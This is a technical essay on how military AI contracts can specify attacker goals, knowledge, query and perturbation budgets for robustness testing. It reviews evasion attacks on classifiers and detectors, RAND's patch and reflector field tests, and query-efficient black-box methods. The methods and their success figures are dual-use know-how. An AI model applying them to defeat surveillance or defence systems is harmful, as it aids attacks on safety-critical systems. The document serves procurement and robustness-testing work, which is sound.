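# Specifying attacker knowledge, access and budget in robustness requirements for military AI

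## What an attack success rate depends on

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model fail by feeding it an input altered for that purpose. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that VGG-19, a widely used image classifier, identifies correctly with 98.23% confidence. Changing the pixel values, none by more than 4 parts in 255, makes the classifier put the picture in the wrong category, though a person cannot see the difference. Similar attacks work on physical objects. Researchers have misled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Both cases appear in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. Attacks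 like these, on a finished model in use, are called evasion. Attackers can also poison the data from which a model learns, which is a separate problem with its own remedies.

A military buyer who worries about evasion can write a robustness requirement into the contract. The requirement is meant to establish, before the buyer accepts the system, that an enemy of a described kind cannot make the system fail more often than a stated rate. Ordinary performance testing cannot establish this because it measures how often the system fails by chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas an attacker searches for the failure instead of relying on chance.

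A clause that demands robustness against adversarial attack without describing the attacker is either untestable or certain to fail, since an attacker without limits could alter the model's stored numbers or replace the picture altogether. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, as part of the defence. Without one, no experiment could properly contradict the claim that the defence works. Attack success rates also depend on the threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing them directly across threat models. People still make such comparisons, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which AI system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons"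 of these rates.

### Two figures and their denominators

Test reports usually give one of two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attack trials that achieve the attacker's stated goal, counted over inputs that the system handles correctly when nobody attacks it:

attack success rate = (correctly handled inputs on which the attack then succeeds) ÷ (all correctly handled inputs that the tester attacks) × 100%

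Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack:

robust accuracy = (inputs still classified correctly under attack) ÷ (all test inputs) × 100%

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly with no attack. A tester then attacks all 1,000. The model still classifies 200 of the 800 correctly, and the 200 images it originally got wrong stay wrong. The tester reports an attack success rate of 75% (600 of 800) and a robust accuracy of 20% (200 of 1,000). Using the same results, a second tester divides the 600 successes by all 1,000 images and reports an attack success rate of 60%. A third counts every wrong answer under attack as a success, including the 200 that were wrong without an attack, and reports 80% (800 of 1,000). If the contract sets a ceiling of 70%, the system passes with the second tester and fails with the other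 two.

Published definitions of attack success rate vary. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly, and that some count any change in the model's answer as a success. Guo and colleagues give a formula that divides by the total number of adversarial examples, without specifying whether the model classified the original inputs correctly.

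Nor can a buyer safely rely on the success rate alone. When the inputs that were already wrong stay wrong, the two figures obey a simple relation:

robust accuracy = accuracy without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, robust accuracy is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or 20%. A much worse model might classify only 300 of the 1,000 images correctly and lose 75 of them under attack. Its attack success rate is 25%, which looks far better than the first model's 75%, but its robust accuracy is 22.5%, almost the same as the first model's. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate and still have low robust accuracy, because it classified few images correctly before the attack.

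Both figures also depend on the attack as much as on the model. A buyer would like to know the result of the best possible attack within the limits, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this is usually intractable to compute exactly, so testers approximate it with the attacks they have. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve under the same threat model, and weak testing makes the model look more robust than it is.

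### Goal, knowledge and access

Researchers were specifying the attacker before the current interest in neural networks. Work on fooling spam filters goes back to 2004, and *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in an IEEE journal in 2014) proposed a general model of the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability. Carlini and colleagues use the same three headings, but a contract needs a finer division. The NIST taxonomy is the current official vocabulary in the United States, though it is voluntary guidance.

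**Goal.** The loosest goal is to cause any error. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes this as C(x′) ≠ y, where C(x) is the class that the model gives to input x, y is the true class and x′ is the altered input. A stricter goal is to cause a specific error, C(x′) = y*, where the attacker picks y* in advance, such as making the model label a tank as an ambulance. Every success at the stricter goal is also a success at the looser one, so the same set of trials can never give a higher success rate under the stricter goal. With a detector, which has to find objects in a scene before naming them, the attacker may want to hide an object altogether. Guo and colleagues list a "disappearance rate" for this, the percentage of objects that the detector misses completely after the change. The denominator problem applies here too, because a detector misses some objects even without an attack.

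An attack meant to cause a specific error is commonly called "targeted". In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) instead use that word for attacks on particular inputs or users, whatever wrong answer results, and warn that the common usage causes confusion. A contract is clearer if it describes the error the attacker is trying to cause instead of relying on the word "targeted".

**Knowledge** is what the attacker knows about the system before interacting with it. Biggio and Roli divide it into the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the model uses), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For a neural network, the most important parts are the architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and the weights (the numbers set by training). A white-box attacker has both and can calculate directly which small changes to an input will do the most damage. A black-box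 attacker does not know the internals but can still build or obtain a surrogate model, design an attack against it, and then use that attack on the real target. This is called a transfer attack. RAND, the US research organisation, has tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the model.

An attack success rate also depends on what the attacker knows about any defences, such as a filter that cleans up images before they reach the model or a detector of suspicious inputs. Carlini and colleagues hold that a threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which only the key is secret. They allow a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Model weights do badly on the first condition, since replacing them means retraining the model, though a military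 buyer may feel entitled to assume more secrecy because the design is classified. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

**Access** is what the attacker can do with the running system. An attacker with no queries never sees the system's output. With labels only, the attacker can submit inputs and see the final decision, such as "truck". With scores, the attacker also sees the model's confidence in some or all of the classes, and can tell whether a small change is helping before the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues therefore distinguish score-based attacks from decision-based attacks, which use only labels, and call the decision-based setting more restrictive.

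An attacker's knowledge of a system and access to it can vary independently. A former employee of the contractor might know the architecture and training data but be unable to submit a single query, while someone who buys the commercial version of the same product might query it all day without knowing how it works inside. The literature does not consistently separate the two. Biggio and colleagues treated feedback from the classifier as knowledge, whereas NIST lists query access as a capability. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts both on one scale from "white-box" to "no-box", which has no good place for the former employee. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) give the number of queries its own field but still class whether the attacker sees labels or scores as knowledge of the model.

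### The four budgets

The **query budget** is the number of inputs the attacker may submit to the target and see answered before the final attack. Duddu and colleagues distinguish budgets of zero, one, a fixed number k, and unlimited queries. An unlimited budget is the natural assumption if the enemy can obtain a copy of the target and run it locally. A small k suits a remote system that logs its users.

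The **perturbation budget** is the largest permitted change to the input. An attack must satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is the limit. The choice of D matters as much as the value of ε, because a system can withstand attacks under one measure and fail under another. Under the L∞ measure, no single pixel may change by more than ε; under L2, the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes; under L0, it applies to how many pixels change, however drastically. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a developer claims robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an attack that stays small under L∞ but exceeds that distance is useful research but does not refute the claim. A supplier under contract would be right to make the same objection.

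They also concede that these neat limits match real threats poorly. Physical attacks need large, visible changes that survive printing, distance and bad light, so the natural budget for a patch on a vehicle is an area in square centimetres. Carlini and colleagues still think that a model which fails under the neat limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A tester can fix a limit ε on the size of the change and report how often the attack succeeds within it. Alternatively, the tester can set no limit, search for the smallest change that causes an error on each input, and report the average or median size. The second method gives a distance rather than a rate, so it cannot show compliance with a success-rate ceiling unless someone also chooses a cut-off distance.

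**Time and computing power.** *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, makes the best-known argument against limiting an attacker's time and computing power. It argues that an artificial cap of, for example, a few thousand attack steps is not meaningful, and that a defence that stretches an attack from one second to ten has not made the model more robust. This seems right for an enemy who can prepare a patch over several months, but less clearly right for one who must compute the attack while a drone is overhead. Acceptance tests, which a delivered system must pass before the buyer accepts it, also have to stop at some point. It therefore seems sensible for a contract to state hours and computing power as a minimum effort for the tester, and to treat them as a limit on the enemy only where the mission imposes one. Money and staff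 also matter, and defence planners often express them through adversary tiers, which grade attackers by skill, funding and organisation.

The **attempt budget** is the number of real attacks, as opposed to rehearsal queries, that the attacker can make when one success counts as a breach. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 20, that chance is about 64%. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula is only a guide. Still, a report of "5%" that omits n leaves out most of what a commander would want to know.

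Published templates do not cover everything an attack success rate depends on. Duddu and colleagues propose a threat model with seven fields: the attacker's role, objective, capability, use of feedback, knowledge of the model, number of queries and knowledge of the data. It has no field for a perturbation limit, a computing budget or a number of attempts.

### "Gray-box" as contract language

Authors agree that a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, more than a black-box attacker and less than a white-box one, but they disagree about which part. The term is still attractive for a contract because it sounds like a reasonable compromise between an enemy who knows everything and one who knows nothing.

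Definitions of a gray-box attacker vary. Duddu and colleagues define one as knowing the architecture and training configuration but not the weights. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, require knowledge of the architecture and the ability to query the model. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, let the attacker know everything except the defence, including the weights and training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, classify an attacker who can only query the model as gray-box, and reserve black-box for transfer attacks that never query it. They acknowledge that this departs from tradition, but argue that the answers to queries are information taken directly from the target. Most other authors call an attacker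 with only query access black-box.

| Source | What a gray-box attacker knows | Has the weights? | Can query the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Architecture and training configuration | No | Set separately |
| Guo and colleagues | For example the architecture, or similar training data | No | Not specified |
| Wei and colleagues | Architecture | No | Yes |
| Biggio and Roli | Typically the features and the kind of algorithm | No | Possibly |
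| Zhang and colleagues | Some internal details, or only the answers to queries | Perhaps some | Yes, and this alone is enough |
| Ramirez and colleagues | Potentially everything except the defence | Yes | Not specified |
| Vassilev and colleagues | A range of cases | In some cases | Set separately |

A clause might require an image classifier with a protective input filter to keep 60% robust accuracy against gray-box attacks. One tester, following Ramirez and colleagues, gets the weights from the supplier but is told nothing about the filter. This tester calculates the most damaging changes for the bare classifier, then runs the altered images through the complete system. Another tester, following Zhang and colleagues, receives no documents and sends the complete system thousands of images while watching the labels. Both tests can fairly be called gray-box, but the second tester may have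 a higher attack success rate despite knowing much less. The filter may remove the changes that the first tester designed without knowing about it, while the second tester has been probing the filter all along and may find images that get through.

A clause that cites NIST for the meaning of "gray-box" would still leave the attacker's knowledge unclear. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes gray-box attacks as a range. Its examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Many authors would call the second case white-box. The taxonomy's glossary has no entry for "white-box", "gray-box" or "black-box".

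"Adaptive" also needs defining, because it is used in two senses. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if they tailor the attack to the particular defence. Duddu and colleagues consider this a misuse of the term. They assume that every attacker knows the defence, and call an attacker adaptive if they revise each query using earlier answers. A supplier could run an adaptive test in the first sense without submitting any preparatory queries to the delivered system, and a buyer who assumed the second sense could not tell from the success rate.

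## RAND's test of what an attacker gains from knowing the model

A system may resist a tester who lacks its weights but fail against one who has them, so a buyer needs to know roughly how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. RAND measured this for the US Defense Department in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), attacking one image classifier at five levels of knowledge. The researchers also tested in the desert whether an attacker who knew everything about a detector could use printed patches to hide a vehicle from a drone. RAND published the report on 12 December 2022, and the classifier was simple even for its time, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Newer experiments broadly agree with them for undefended models but contradict them for defended ones.

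In the study's scenario, US forces look for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. AI systems screen the data because people can examine only a small part of it. The enemy tries to make the AI miss the asset. The researchers left out decoys, which aim to cause false alarms, and attacks on the AI through the defender's computer network.

### Five levels of knowledge

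The target of the knowledge experiment was a small convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. It classified 73% of images correctly when not under attack.

They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. This calculates, for every pixel, which direction of change would increase the model's error, and then shifts all the pixels by the same amount in the harmful direction:

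x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the model's error on the original image x, ∇ₓL is the gradient (how L responds to a small change in each pixel) and ε is the size of the shift. The method takes a single step. An attacker without the weights has to calculate the gradient on a surrogate model.

The researchers trained a surrogate for each of the four levels below full knowledge. An attacker without the training data used a different set of images, apparently also from CIFAR-10. An attacker without the architecture guessed it incorrectly. According to the main text, the surrogate had 32 hidden layers and the target had 64, but a note describes the target as a three-layer network, so 32 and 64 may be the numbers of units in a layer. The attacker then made 10,000 altered images that were new to the target.

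| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 points | 8% | 89% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% | 86% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% | 78% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% | 79% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% | 75% |

RAND reported the falls in accuracy. The success rates in the last column are those falls divided by the 73% of images that the model originally classified correctly (65 ÷ 73 is about 89%, and 55 ÷ 73 is about 75%). As in the earlier example, this assumes that images the model originally got wrong stay wrong. If the attack corrected some of them, it must have made the model misclassify more of the images it originally got right to produce the same overall accuracy, so the true success rates could be higher than these figures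 but not lower.

An attacker with the training data and the architecture did only 2 points worse than one with the weights. For an attacker starting with neither, the architecture alone added 3 points, the training data alone added 2, and the two together added 8. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, because the report gives only one figure for each level of knowledge, and a second surrogate trained in the same way could easily have done slightly better or worse.

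These results weakly support the report's recommendation that the department prioritize protecting model weights and training data. Architecture alone helped the attacker slightly more than training data alone. The researchers concede in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker only "minor attack advantages", and they advise the department to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against its effect. In this experiment, secrecy mostly made more work for the attacker. Someone with the weights can start designing attacks at once, someone with only the training data must first train a model, and someone with neither must also collect and label images.

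The researchers also checked whether the uninformed attacker had done well only because its images closely resembled the target's. They heavily blurred the surrogate's training images and repeated the attack. The target's accuracy under attack rose only slightly, from 18% to 20%.

Two possible defences had mixed results. A defender who fears theft of the weights could split the training data, train several models and keep some in reserve. But splitting the data made the models more vulnerable to an attacker who knew nothing about them. Under the uninformed attack, three models each trained on a third of the data were 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. The other defence was to scramble the pixels of every image in a secret way before the model processed it. This made the attacks much less effective at every level of attacker knowledge, but reduced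 the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

### Why the gap was small, and when it widens

The RAND researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that an attacker's surrogate ends up very similar to the target. The choice of attack probably mattered too, because a one-step attack uses the gradient only at the original image and so exploits little of the detail in the exact weights. The report also gives no value for ε, although the attacker could change every pixel. If ε is large enough, almost any attack works and knowing the model makes little difference. The results may have been close to that point, since 8% accuracy is already below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

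A stronger attack can narrow the gap. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, ran a similar comparison at Thales, the French defence company, on five models that detect faked faces. No pixel could change by more than 9 parts in 255. The one-step attack succeeded on 71.7% of images when the attacker had the target model, and on 56.5% when the attacker had the same training data but a different architecture. Projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient calculation over several small steps within the same total limit, succeeded on 99.6% and 89.8%, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 10. A third attack, designed for deepfake detectors, had a gap of 26 points. These rates count every attacked image that the model got wrong, including any it would have got wrong anyway. Even so, the first two gaps are close to the 11 points between full knowledge and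 training data alone in RAND's experiment.

Defending the model affects what an attacker gains from knowing it much more. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked images to the training set. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 5,000 photographs, with changes limited to 4 parts in 255 per pixel. It counted any change in the model's answer as a success. Against the undefended version, the best transfer attack succeeded about 87% to 90% of the time, so full knowledge could add at most 13 percentage points. Against the adversarially trained version, a standard white-box attack succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for transfer attacks and 16% for an attack that could query the target. Against the strongest defended models, white-box attacks succeeded 26% to 28%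 of the time and transfer attacks at most 1.1%.

Under a contract that capped attack success at 10%, the defended ResNet-50 would therefore pass a transfer test but fail a white-box test by a wide margin. An undefended model would get roughly the same result in both tests, and a buyer who relied on RAND's figures might conclude that the choice of test hardly matters.

Djilani and colleagues also varied whether the attacker's surrogate was adversarially trained. RAND's experiment could not vary this, because its target had no defence during the five-level comparison. Against one of the strongest defended models, switching to a defended surrogate raised the success of one transfer attack from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against an undefended target, the same switch reduced success by an average of 35 percentage points across the attacks. An attacker therefore gains a good deal from knowing whether the target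 was adversarially trained, even without knowing its weights. A contract that lists only architecture, weights and training data under "knowledge" does not specify whether the attacker knows this.

A result can also be labelled "white-box" even though the attacker never had the weights of the model under test. Serrano and colleagues retrained their detectors on attacked images, but they built all their test attacks on the original, undefended versions. One form of adversarial training cut the average success rate of three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2% when the attacker's model had the same architecture as the target, and from 68.7% to 34.2% when the architectures differed. After the retraining, the attacker with the matching architecture did worse than the other, presumably because the defended model had learned from images attacked in the same way. The 1.1% success rate after training on all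 three attacks measures resistance to an attacker who stole a copy of the model made before it was retrained.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) also built their gradient-based attacks on undefended models, then tried them on 240 image classifiers with varied training data, architectures and mixes of classes. Adversarial training helped most when the attacker's and target's architectures matched. It made the model more vulnerable in 20.5% of all assessments, though mostly to attacks that had rarely worked before. The study extends *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), which found that attacks lose a non-negligible part of their effect when the attacker's training conditions differ from the target's. The defended models never faced a true white-box attack, so neither result contradicts the principle that a model robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a weaker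 one. To get a white-box test of the defended model, a contract can require the tester to build the attacks on the exact version the supplier delivers, with its defences switched on.

### The Jeep and the drone

Changing every pixel of an image requires access to the image file. An enemy in the field can only change the scene, so the RAND researchers tested adversarial patches, printed patterns that disrupt a detector when they appear in its view. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with patches on the vehicle, on the ground along its route, and without any patches.

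The researchers ran the video through three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The attacker knew all three completely, and optimised the patches to be printable and to work at a range of sizes. When the researchers added patches digitally to the images the detectors had been trained on, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches were much less effective. They interfered with the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres), but above roughly that height the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

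Even the effect at 100 feet was modest. In the report's examples, the detector reported the Jeep as two objects instead of one. A test that scores the accuracy of the detector's boxes would count this as an error in locating the vehicle. But the enemy in the scenario wanted the vehicle to go unnoticed, and an analyst who looked at either box would have found a Jeep. The report does not give a success rate for the printed patches at each height, so readers cannot compare them directly with the digital ones.

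The detectors were poorly suited to the task. Two were trained on satellite images of towns and suburbs, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the vehicle a building. Without patches, all three still located the vehicle in most frames.

The researchers concluded from this test that hiding something from real surveillance distances might take a patch the size of a football field, which would rule out hiding moving vehicles. That extrapolation depends on the camera, because a longer lens puts more pixels on the same patch from the same height. The 100-foot limit therefore applies only to this drone camera and these patches. A requirement would be more precise if it stated how many pixels the vehicle spans in the image.

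More recent work on overhead cameras is less reassuring for the defender. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, and printed a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres to cover much of a car's roof. In their physical tests, the detector's confidence that it was seeing an object fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. Strips placed around the car worked best in digital tests, but the roof patch did better outdoors, so a supplier who used digital tests to choose which attack to try outdoors would have chosen the weaker one.

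Whether a fall in confidence leads to a missed detection depends on the system's reporting threshold. If the detector's normal confidence is 0.95, the patch would reduce it to between 0.19 and 0.33. A system that reports everything above 0.25 would miss the car at 0.19 but find it at 0.33. The acceptance test therefore has to use the threshold that the system will use in service.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, call a printed patch a "cheap and persistent" way to corrupt a system that relies on aerial images. They consider overhead patches relatively easy to move from digital to physical use, because there is less obstruction and the viewing angle changes less. RAND argued almost the opposite, that the enemy cannot control the angle or scale of the image. The difference comes largely from the setting. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used a stationary camera above a street,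 where the attacker can predict how large the patch will look, whereas RAND's drone changed height and position. A base with fixed cameras on masts resembles the street more than RAND's desert, so RAND's results with the Jeep should give little reassurance to a buyer protecting such a base.

### Radar and speech

For the radar part of the study, the RAND researchers used corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that return a strong signal and appear as bright spots in the image. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, then simulated a reflector one foot wide at the centre of each vehicle. They scored the detector by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100% that combines how well it finds objects with how well it identifies them. The centred reflectors lowered the score from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect.

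After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors at the centre of the vehicles, its score recovered to 56%. They took this as evidence that the tactic is poor, and added that bright spots would attract attention anyway. The recovery shows that a defender can adapt to an attack they have seen. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a scene completely, and an enemy could also move the reflectors. If a supplier may retrain on the tester's attack before the acceptance test, the contract needs to require testing with a new attack after the retraining. The reflector test required no knowledge of the model, so it would be the same at every level of attacker knowledge in the earlier table.

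The speech experiment appears to support RAND's scepticism, but it has a flaw. The researchers took Mandarin voice recordings from 100 speakers and tried to stop a model from identifying who was talking. The model was right 82% of the time on unaltered clips. Its accuracy fell to 75% with the volume turned down, 70% under an adversarial attack, 56% with added static and 32% at a lower sampling rate. Two of the three simpler methods therefore worked better than the adversarial attack, and the report presents this as a result for an "omniscient adversary".

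The adversarial attack, however, was designed for speech-to-text models. Against its intended target it could reach 100% success, with about a minute of computing for each second of audio. The test therefore compared crude noise with an attack built for another task, and cannot show how an attacker with full knowledge of the speaker-identification model would have done. The researchers found that the attack stopped working when played through the air, because recording and background noise overwhelmed it. They also cite a newer attack that needs only queries and had 70% to 100% success over the air in laboratory conditions, and they acknowledge that attacks on speech systems might be approaching practical use.

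### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's most memorable argument against patches on vehicles is a calculation. Suppose a patch fools the detector on 99% of video frames. The system would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which the researchers consider enough for a well-designed algorithm to track it. The calculation assumes 30 frames per second:

average time between detections = 1 ÷ (frames per second × chance that the patch fails on a frame) = 1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

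The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the frame rate. A system that analyses one frame per second, perhaps to save computing power or radio bandwidth, would detect the vehicle every 100 seconds on average. The figure is also only an average. If errors are independent, about 37% of 100-frame stretches would contain no detection.

The assumption that frames are independent is the weaker one. Consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so a patch that fools the detector on one frame will probably fool it on the next. RAND's own field test is some evidence for this, because the patches' effect depended on the drone's height, which changes little between frames.

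A patch that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames could succeed on almost every mission or almost none, depending on how its failures are spread across flights. A ten-minute flight at 30 frames per second produces 18,000 frames. If failures are independent from frame to frame, the system will detect the vehicle in about 180 of them, and the chance that it never does so is effectively zero. If each flight is instead all or nothing, depending on the light and the route, the patch will work on every frame in 99 flights out of 100 and on no frame in the remaining one, so the attacker will succeed on 99% of missions. Real flights will fall somewhere between these extremes, and the per-frame rate is not enough to determine where.

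To stay hidden, the attacker has to succeed on every frame. If each of n frames independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of staying hidden throughout is pⁿ, so more frames make the attack harder. An attempt budget describes the opposite case, in which the attacker needs only one success and benefits from more attempts. A contract has to specify whether it is counting attempts or frames that must all succeed.

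One correct frame may not help the defender much. Detectors also raise false alarms, so a tracking algorithm may require several detections before it reports an object. If it requires three within one second, and errors are independent, a vehicle with a 99% effective patch would trigger a report about once every five minutes. RAND's case study shows how badly a system can handle intermittent detections. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions each time.

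A buyer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing whole passes over the target, at the frame rate the system will use, with the tracking software running. The useful results are the share of passes in which the system never reports the vehicle and the longest time it loses the vehicle.

### How far RAND's conclusion reaches

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects "pose less risk to DoD applications than academic research currently implies". In their view, such attacks require too much knowledge and are too hard to deliver, and ordinary camouflage or jamming is often cheaper and more effective. They could not reproduce some published attacks, so they suspected that the literature contains cherry-picked examples. They also expected that combining several kinds of sensor would make deception harder, since a printed patch does not affect radar. They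 did not test this by attacking a combined system, and the Uber case, in which two of three types of sensor failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, shows that different sensors can fail together.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris take a similar view, arguing that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attack, because current defences are expensive and reduce accuracy, and other design choices may remove the risk. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite the RAND study and agree that academic attacks may fail in real situations.

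RAND's claim that attacks demand too much knowledge fits poorly with its own experiment, in which an attacker who had neither the architecture nor the training data reduced accuracy from 73% to 18%. The researchers considered that enough to disrupt operations. In the field test, the attacker knew everything and still failed above 100 feet, so distance and camera resolution protected the Jeep rather than secrecy. RAND's reassurance therefore applies to systems that view their targets from far away and from unpredictable angles, and is weaker for fixed cameras and short ranges. It also rests on one vehicle, one location and one method of making patches, and the researchers acknowledge that they explored only a few of the possible combinations of model and attack.

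The researchers excluded attacks through the network from the study because an enemy who had broken in could do more damage in other ways. But they also note that such an intruder could alter data subtly and remain in place. An enemy might well prefer a detector that quietly misses one convoy to an outage that everyone notices. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, consider cyber attacks on the AI part of a system often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has network access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks, but it also recommends that testers attack the AI component.

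The limits that made the printed patches fail do not apply to an intruder who can alter the image file. For that attacker, the relevant evidence is the digital test, in which detection fell to nearly zero. A buyer who wants to rely on RAND's conclusion should therefore include its main condition in the threat model, which is that the attacker can change objects in the scene but not the data after the sensor has recorded it. The buyer should also have separate evidence that the network can keep the attacker out.

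## Black-box attacks with and without a query limit

In RAND's experiment, the attackers who lacked the weights designed their images on a surrogate and never saw the target's outputs. Other black-box attackers can send the target practice images, see its outputs and adjust. These queries help greatly against an undefended model but may add only a few percentage points against a well-defended one. A clause requiring resistance to "black-box attack" covers both kinds of attacker but does not specify how many queries they can make or how much each output reveals.

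In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research. This is not the *SoK* by Duddu and colleagues.) They found that researchers often compared attacks that made different assumptions about the attacker, and that some claims of progress disappeared when the assumptions were the same.

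### Four assumptions about the attacker

Suya and colleagues sort the attacks by four assumptions:

| Assumption | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final attack | None, or interactive |
| Content of each answer | The label only; scores for the top few classes; scores for every class |
| Similarity of the attacker's data to the target's training data | No overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap |
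| Amount of data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

Ready-made models complicate the last two rows, because an attacker with no images can download a model trained on suitable ones. The survey records this attacker as having no data, but rates data quality by the downloaded model's training data.

Sorting the attacks this way exposed large gaps. Only one attack was designed for an attacker who sees scores for the top few classes, although commercial services commonly return these scores. None was designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target model's training data. A foreign army could well be in this position, since it has plenty of footage of its own vehicles but not the buyer's training images. If a supplier reports that no published attack works under such conditions, the reason may be that nobody has tried to develop one.

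The scheme is too coarse to copy into a contract. It separates attackers who can't query the model from those who can, but it puts an attacker with 100 queries in the same category as one with 10 million.

### What changed when the assumptions were equal

The inventors of ODS-RGF presented it as an improvement on the older Square Attack, but ODS-RGF used four surrogate models and Square Attack used none. In one experiment, Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same help in the simplest way they could. They designed altered images on the surrogates, sent them to the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images that had failed.

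| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying the surrogates' images | 100% | 117 |

The success rates are almost the same, but the surrogates cut the older attack's average number of queries to about a twentieth. A limit of a few hundred queries might therefore stop an attacker without surrogates but barely hinder one who has them, so the clause has to specify whether the attacker has surrogates.

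Another experiment showed attackers the model's top class and its score, and gave them up to 100,000 queries to make the model choose a specific wrong class. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to this setting. Their version had a success rate of over 30% and clearly beat the only existing attack designed for the setting. But SignFlip, an attack that uses only the top class and not its score, mostly did better than both.

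That result reflects the current tools, since an attacker who sees scores can always ignore them. But a tester who has scores and runs only score-based attacks may report a lower success rate than one who sees only labels, so if a contract grants the attacker scores, it should require the tester to try label attacks too.

### Learning from scores

A black-box attacker who can see the model's scores has to estimate the most damaging changes, which a white-box attacker can calculate. The obvious method, changing one pixel value at a time and watching the score, would take hundreds of thousands of queries for a single step, because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values.

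Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. The attacker generates a faint random pattern, adds it to the image and asks for the score of the class they want. They then subtract the same pattern from the original image and ask again. If adding the pattern gives 0.23 and subtracting it gives 0.18, the pattern points roughly the right way. Averaging over many patterns, each weighted by its effect on the score, gives an estimate of the best direction:

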